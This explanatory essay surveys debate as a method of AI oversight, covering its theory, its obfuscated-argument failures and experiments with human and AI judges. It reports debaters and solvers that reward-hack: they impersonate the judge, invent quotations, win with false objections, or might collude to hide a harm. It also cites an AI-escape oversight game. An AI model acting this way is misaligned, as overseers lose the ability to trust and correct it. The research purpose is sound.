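An overseer who can't judge a plan herself may still be able to judge an argument about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems on this basis in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two AI debaters see a question or a proposed action. Each states its answer, and they then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The overseer, a human, then judges which debater gave the most true and useful information.

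The reward is zero-sum, so whatever one debater wins, the other loses. Developers would train a model to debate by having it play against a copy of itself, as later versions of AlphaGo did to learn Go. Both debaters may give the same answer, so neither has to defend a falsehood, and Irving and colleagues hope that each will do best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Their central claim is that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they think experiments will have to settle.

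### A debate about a power line

Suppose the grid engineer is judging a plan to send extra current through the northern line on a hot afternoon. The current is within the line's limit, so on her own she would approve the plan. She doesn't know that part of the line runs over trees that nobody has cut back this year. Heavy current makes a line heat up and sag, and if this one touches a tree, the city will lose power. Both debaters have read the company's invoices and can work out this risk.

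Alice, the debater that proposed the plan, says that the current is within the limit. Bob says that the line will sag into the trees. Alice answers that a contractor cuts the trees back every spring. Bob points to this spring's invoice, which leaves out the stretch between towers 40 and 44. The engineer opens the invoice, sees that the stretch is missing and gives Bob the win. She only had to check the one document Bob pointed her to, without foreseeing the blackout or reading the company's other invoices.

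An agent rated on its own would have had no reason to mention the invoice, because doing so would have lowered its rating. Bob mentions it to avoid losing the debate. Once Alice learns to expect this, it has a reason to propose a better plan.

This works only if Bob knows about the trees, does better by revealing them than by keeping quiet, and can reduce the dispute to something the engineer can check. Without the invoice, she would have only Bob's word against Alice's. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees it.

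Bob is likely to know most of what Alice knows if both are copies of one model, because they learned the same things in training. But Bob may not know what Alice found or thought while preparing this plan, such as the secret input that produced a random-looking string. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activity from earlier turns. This would make deliberate lies easy to discover, but some could still be hard to refute.

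Now suppose the contractor billed for the whole line, but the crew skipped the same stretch. Neither debater has any sign of this. Bob can say that something might be wrong with the trees, but it could say that about any line. If the engineer rejected plans because of such doubts, Bob would win every debate and she would learn nothing. So she approves the plan, and the line fails.

Debate therefore aims only to let the overseer know what the agent knows. Barnes and Christiano described a similar goal in *Debate update* (2020). They were concerned with harm from misalignment, not incompetence. If a model recommends a plan because it expects certain consequences, they wanted it to tell people what those consequences are.

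Debate can still bring out harms that the proposer never considered. Alice has little reason to look for drawbacks in its own plan, but Bob is rewarded for finding them, so debate is more likely to reveal consequences that the model could have foreseen with some effort. Ordinary ratings can encourage a habit of not examining a plan's harms, and debate may help with this.

### How far a limited judge can get

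Irving and colleagues used an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Working alone, this judge can solve only problems in the class P. If one agent may give it a solution to check, it can settle problems in NP, such as very large Sudokus. If two agents argue perfectly for enough turns, it can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer could solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it took. One such problem is finding perfect play in Go, if the length of the game is limited.

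Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose Alice says how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰, a range too large for the judge to check number by number. Alice must also say how many are in the lower half, and the judge subtracts to get the figure for the upper half. If the total is wrong, the figure for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks a half whose figure is wrong. Alice then divides that half in the same way, and so on. After 100 divisions a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

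But Bob has to know which half is wrong each time. The theorem makes this possible by assuming that both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues therefore offer the theorem only as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

They also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. A program given six randomly chosen pixels identified the digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, each arguing for a digit it had named beforehand, the program chose the honest debater's digit 88.9% of the time.

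### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano tested debate with people arguing about physics problems. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither could find the mistake. They called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

They illustrated it with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick mathematical test shows that it is the product of smaller numbers, but not which ones. A dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors below some number X and none above X, and therefore has none at all. The honest debater knows that one of these statements is false, but loses if it attacks the wrong one. To reliably identify the false statement for any X, it would have to be able to find the factors, which would take far too much computing.

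Barnes and Christiano didn't think a judge would fall for this example, because the honest proof is so much simpler. In the physics debates, honest and dishonest arguments were harder to tell apart. To build a dishonest one, a debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if its answer is wrong, then repeats this many times. If the answer is wrong, ten such claims have only about one chance in 1,000 of all being true, so at least one is almost certainly false, but even the debater doesn't know which.

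Honest arguments can also have hundreds of steps that all need to be right. If one step out of 1,000 is wrong and the judge has time to check ten, she has a 1% chance of finding it. If she misses it, she can't tell the dishonest argument from an honest one.

This is a serious problem for an overseer who needs to know what the agent knows. Bob may have learned to recognise a bad plan from thousands of similar cases in training, yet be unable to say what is wrong with it. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate may be reliable only for arguments short enough to search for flaws, or robust enough that a few flaws wouldn't overturn them. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by either kind.

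### Writing out every step

One response is to make Alice write out the whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) studies debates in which Alice does this, Bob challenges one step, and the judge checks only that step. Each step is simple enough for Bob to check, so Bob can find the flaw by going through them one by one. The method is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

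Suppose a problem takes T steps to solve, some of which call for human judgment. "Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate" proves that the honest debater can always win with about T log T steps of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments needed doesn't grow with T, so a plan with a million-step justification needs no more human checking than one with a hundred steps. Both results also hold when one debater has to come up with the solution, as long as people could verify it by studying the argument for long enough.

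The proof uses cross-examination, in which the other participants can question fresh copies of a debater that haven't seen the rest of the debate. This makes it harder for a lying debater to change its story.

Human judgments vary, and a second theorem allows for this. In the paper's example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out any study with a clear methodological flaw. Alice leaves one out and estimates that 75% of people would say it has such a flaw. If Bob objects, human raters judge only whether that study has a clear methodological flaw. Alice wins if close to 75% of them say it does, and otherwise Bob wins.

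Here the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The number of judgments still doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how much small errors in individual judgments can change the final answer. Even when K is 1, the procedure in the paper requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step. A practical version would have to use a much rougher estimate.

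Both theorems assume that Alice can write the argument in steps that people could check, and that the debaters can predict people's judgments very accurately. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI system's own reasoning may be short even when the version people can check is far too long for it to write. The theorems also treat human judgment as correct, so Bob gains nothing by objecting to a wrong step that everyone would accept.

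Two papers explore ways to reduce the work further. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for similarly efficient methods that need only one AI system and no opponent. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) concludes that a judge's reading very little of a debate's transcript can be enough, even for complex tasks.

### Putting odds on each step

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Alice, the prover, divides its claim into a few parts instead of writing everything out. Bob, the estimator, doesn't have to find the flaw, only say how likely each part is to be true. Alice then picks one part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. They repeat the process with that part until they reach a question simple enough for a human to judge.

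Suppose Alice's claim is false because one of its ten parts is false, and neither debater knows which. Under the older rules, Bob has to pick a part to attack and gets it wrong nine times in ten. Under the new rules, Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, Alice gains 0.1 if the part is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. The average is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

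Alice therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw. Bob can also say with certainty that at least one of the ten parts is false, so the claim they are meant to support gets a probability of zero.

The theorem has two halves. If Alice is honest, its expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly every question, whatever Bob does. Here d is the number of times they divide the claim, and ρ measures how fragile the argument is. And whatever strategy Alice uses, some Bob with moderately more computing power can hold Alice's average payoff to at most

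(share of questions Alice answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η gets smaller as Bob does more work. To earn as much as possible, Alice has to answer correctly.

The first half assumes that Alice can answer every part of the argument correctly and that the argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about its parts can't add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. If each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong.

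For example, suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong before they stopped being a majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being wrong. By contrast, a chain of 100 steps that must all be right has a ρ of 100, so a 1% chance of error in each step could leave the conclusion with no support.

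An honest Alice whose only argument is a long chain like this will lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the method can't distinguish such an argument from a dishonest one. So an overseer who relies on the method will reject some good plans, as she would if she rejected everything she didn't understand. But Bob can now use its hunches. If it has learned that plans like this usually fail, it can give Alice's claims low probabilities, and Alice has to answer with evidence that doesn't depend on any one step.

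Each stage of the argument must also have few parts, because Bob's work grows in proportion to 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. With ten parts, that factor is about a billion. The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which a July 2026 revision corrected by changing the definition of stability.

### Debates about a text that the judge can't see

Many experiments have given debaters more knowledge than the judge by hiding a text from her. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, had 19 people, most of them experienced debaters, debate and judge questions about science fiction stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judges saw only the debaters' arguments and short quotations, which the software marked as genuine.

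Judges chose the right one of two answers 84% of the time after a debate, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer in half of the cases. On average they saw only 3.5% of the story. In about half of the mistakes with a single adviser, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest adviser. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, judges' accuracy did not clearly differ between debate and a single adviser. GPT-4 was poor at quoting useful evidence and at lying.

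In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), AI debaters did much better on similar questions. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%.

These results support debate in cases like the invoice example, where the judge needs a fact that she would understand if someone showed it to her. They are weaker evidence about cases where she has all the facts but can't follow the reasoning. The debaters also had quotations that they couldn't fake. Michael and colleagues caution that they haven't shown that debate draws out everything the debaters know, since some arguments may be too complex for the judge.

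### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Debate helps less when the judge can read the passage too. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) take this as a sign that some of the earlier gains came from finding evidence rather than checking it better. They report that Zachary Kenton and colleagues found smaller gains over a single adviser when they tested weaker AI judges on mathematics, programming, logic and images in 2024.

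Elasky and colleagues then ran their own test on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A stronger model proposed a solution and defended it. In a debate, another copy of that model could agree or disagree with the solution. A weaker judge saw the whole problem and solution and decided whether the solution was correct.

In three of five pairs of models, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the other two pairs, it made no clear difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling good solutions from bad ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but these results are what one would expect if the opponent has to know something the judge doesn't.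 Later rounds of argument brought no measurable improvement, so a single critique may be enough when nobody is training the models to win.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested how debate affects judges who start with mistaken beliefs. They had 507 people judge pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half began with a false belief about the general topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the opposing statements. Judges were right 41% of the time before the debate and 58% afterwards, while a single adviser made no significant difference. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, although the drop may have been due to chance.

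| Judges and debaters | What the judges lacked | Without debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (2023) | The story | 74% with one adviser | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (2023) | The story | 80% with one adviser | 78% |
| People judging GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | The story | 78% with one adviser | 88% |
| AI judging GPT-4 Turbo (2024) | The story | 54% with one adviser | 76% |
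| People judging Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | Expertise | 41% before the debate | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 judging Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | Some ability | 85% before the debate | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude Opus 4.5 (2026) | Some ability | 85% before the debate | 79% |

The experiments used different questions, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. Still, the people in the 2026 study improved a good deal even though no text was hidden from them, which suggests that debate can do more than find quotations. But they were still wrong 42% of the time on questions with only two answers, which is too often for an overseer to approve dangerous actions this way.

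### Wider gaps in ability

In a debate about a future system, the judge may be much further behind the debaters than in these experiments. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how this gap affects the results of four games between an overseer and a system that tries to defeat it. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games out of eleven. Each model had one rating for general ability, based on people's votes between chatbots' answers, and separate ratings for its skill at the games.

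In the main debate test, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were hardly any better at misleading them. That is encouraging compared with the game of spotting hidden flaws in code, where greater capability helped attackers more than overseers.

Engels and colleagues then considered a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees one that is stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so two steps that each succeed 72% of the time succeed together only about 52% of the time. For a total gap of 400 points, they chose the number of steps that worked best and estimated these chances of success:

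| Game | Overseer succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (finding the secret killer in a group) | 13.5% |
| Finding hidden flaws in code | 10.0% |
| Stopping an AI system's escape in a simulation | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge learns almost nothing from the debate. Debate looks far better than the other games largely because a judge who tosses a coin is right half the time, while an overseer who acts at random in the other games almost never wins. The estimates come from lines fitted to older models, and newer models may not follow them. Still, the estimates don't support the hope that debate lets a judge oversee a system no matter how far ahead it is.

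### Whether judges fall for falsehoods

A common objection is that training an AI system to convince people will teach it to deceive them. Irving and colleagues take this seriously because people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They reply that a liar in a debate has to be more convincing than an equally able opponent who can point out the lie. They also suggest using several judges, choosing people who judge well, and working out which questions people can't judge reliably.

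Khan and colleagues found some support for this reply. Selecting more persuasive arguments made judges more accurate when two debaters opposed each other, but less accurate when there was only one adviser. In the debates, persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. But they only chose among arguments that existing models produced, and training gives a model many more chances to discover what fools the judge.

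Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained the debaters. A model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model judged whether its answers were right. When the solver had no opponent, it learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions included text that impersonated the judge or a critic. Its rewards kept rising while the share of correct answers fell.

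In the debate version, the same model also learned to criticise solutions, and it received more reward when the judge rejected them. The judge stayed reliable for much longer. On new problems, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the real answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Debate also kept accuracy near its peak, which matters more in practice because without the real answers nobody would know when to stop training.

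However, this worked only after the researchers limited critiques to 150 words. In earlier runs, the critic learned to write very long critiques and won nearly every debate, whether or not the solution was right. Kenton and colleagues think that fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers restrict the debaters. With an even weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and arithmetic errors, and the judge often believed it. Letting the solver reply made the judge more reliable. Kenton and colleagues also describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the solver became more accurate but the critic learned to win with false objections.

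In another test, the researchers gave the critic the correct answers during training. It learned to recognise wrong solutions well, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth. So a critic can recognise that an answer is wrong and still fail to convince the judge, even when the answer is a number that anyone could check by solving the problem.

In the study by Carro and colleagues, a weighted vote raised the accuracy of groups of human judges from 46% to 65%, but it gave no significant benefit to AI judges. When judges of the same kind discussed a question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer corrected it. In more varied groups, the reverse was true. This is some reason to choose judges who differ from one another, though it doesn't show that people could resist a debater trained for months to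 persuade them.

### Two copies of one model

An opponent copied from the same model will miss whatever the proposer misses, and because AI systems share errors, a model from another company will probably miss many of the same things. A copy is still a good choice for giving the overseer what the agent knows, because a different opponent would have different blind spots but might not know what Alice knows about the trees. Developers who can afford both could use the copy to look for hidden consequences and the outside model to look for things that neither copy has noticed.

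Two copies may also have the same goal. If the model has come to favour blackouts, Bob may keep quiet about the trees and let Alice win. Irving and colleagues rely on the zero-sum reward to prevent this. They advise against rewarding both debaters when both seem honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

That is a good reply if the debaters care only about winning. Suppose Bob gets 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. If it stays silent and loses, it scores 2 points less than if it speaks up and wins, so it will speak up if it wants only points. But if Bob values a blackout at more than 2 points, it will stay silent, and it will look to the engineer as if nobody could find anything wrong with the plan. The argument for matching knowledge has the same weakness, because it assumes that the agent seeks high ratings. Engels and colleagues note that advanced debaters might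 work together to deceive the judge, but left this possibility out of their study.

Kenton and colleagues tested a mild version of the problem by instructing the solver to give wrong answers and, in some runs, telling the critic to mislead the judge. Training soon overrode the solver's instructions and raised its accuracy to about the same level as before, though the misled judge became less reliable. An instruction in a prompt is much easier to override than a learned goal, and they left learned goals for later work.
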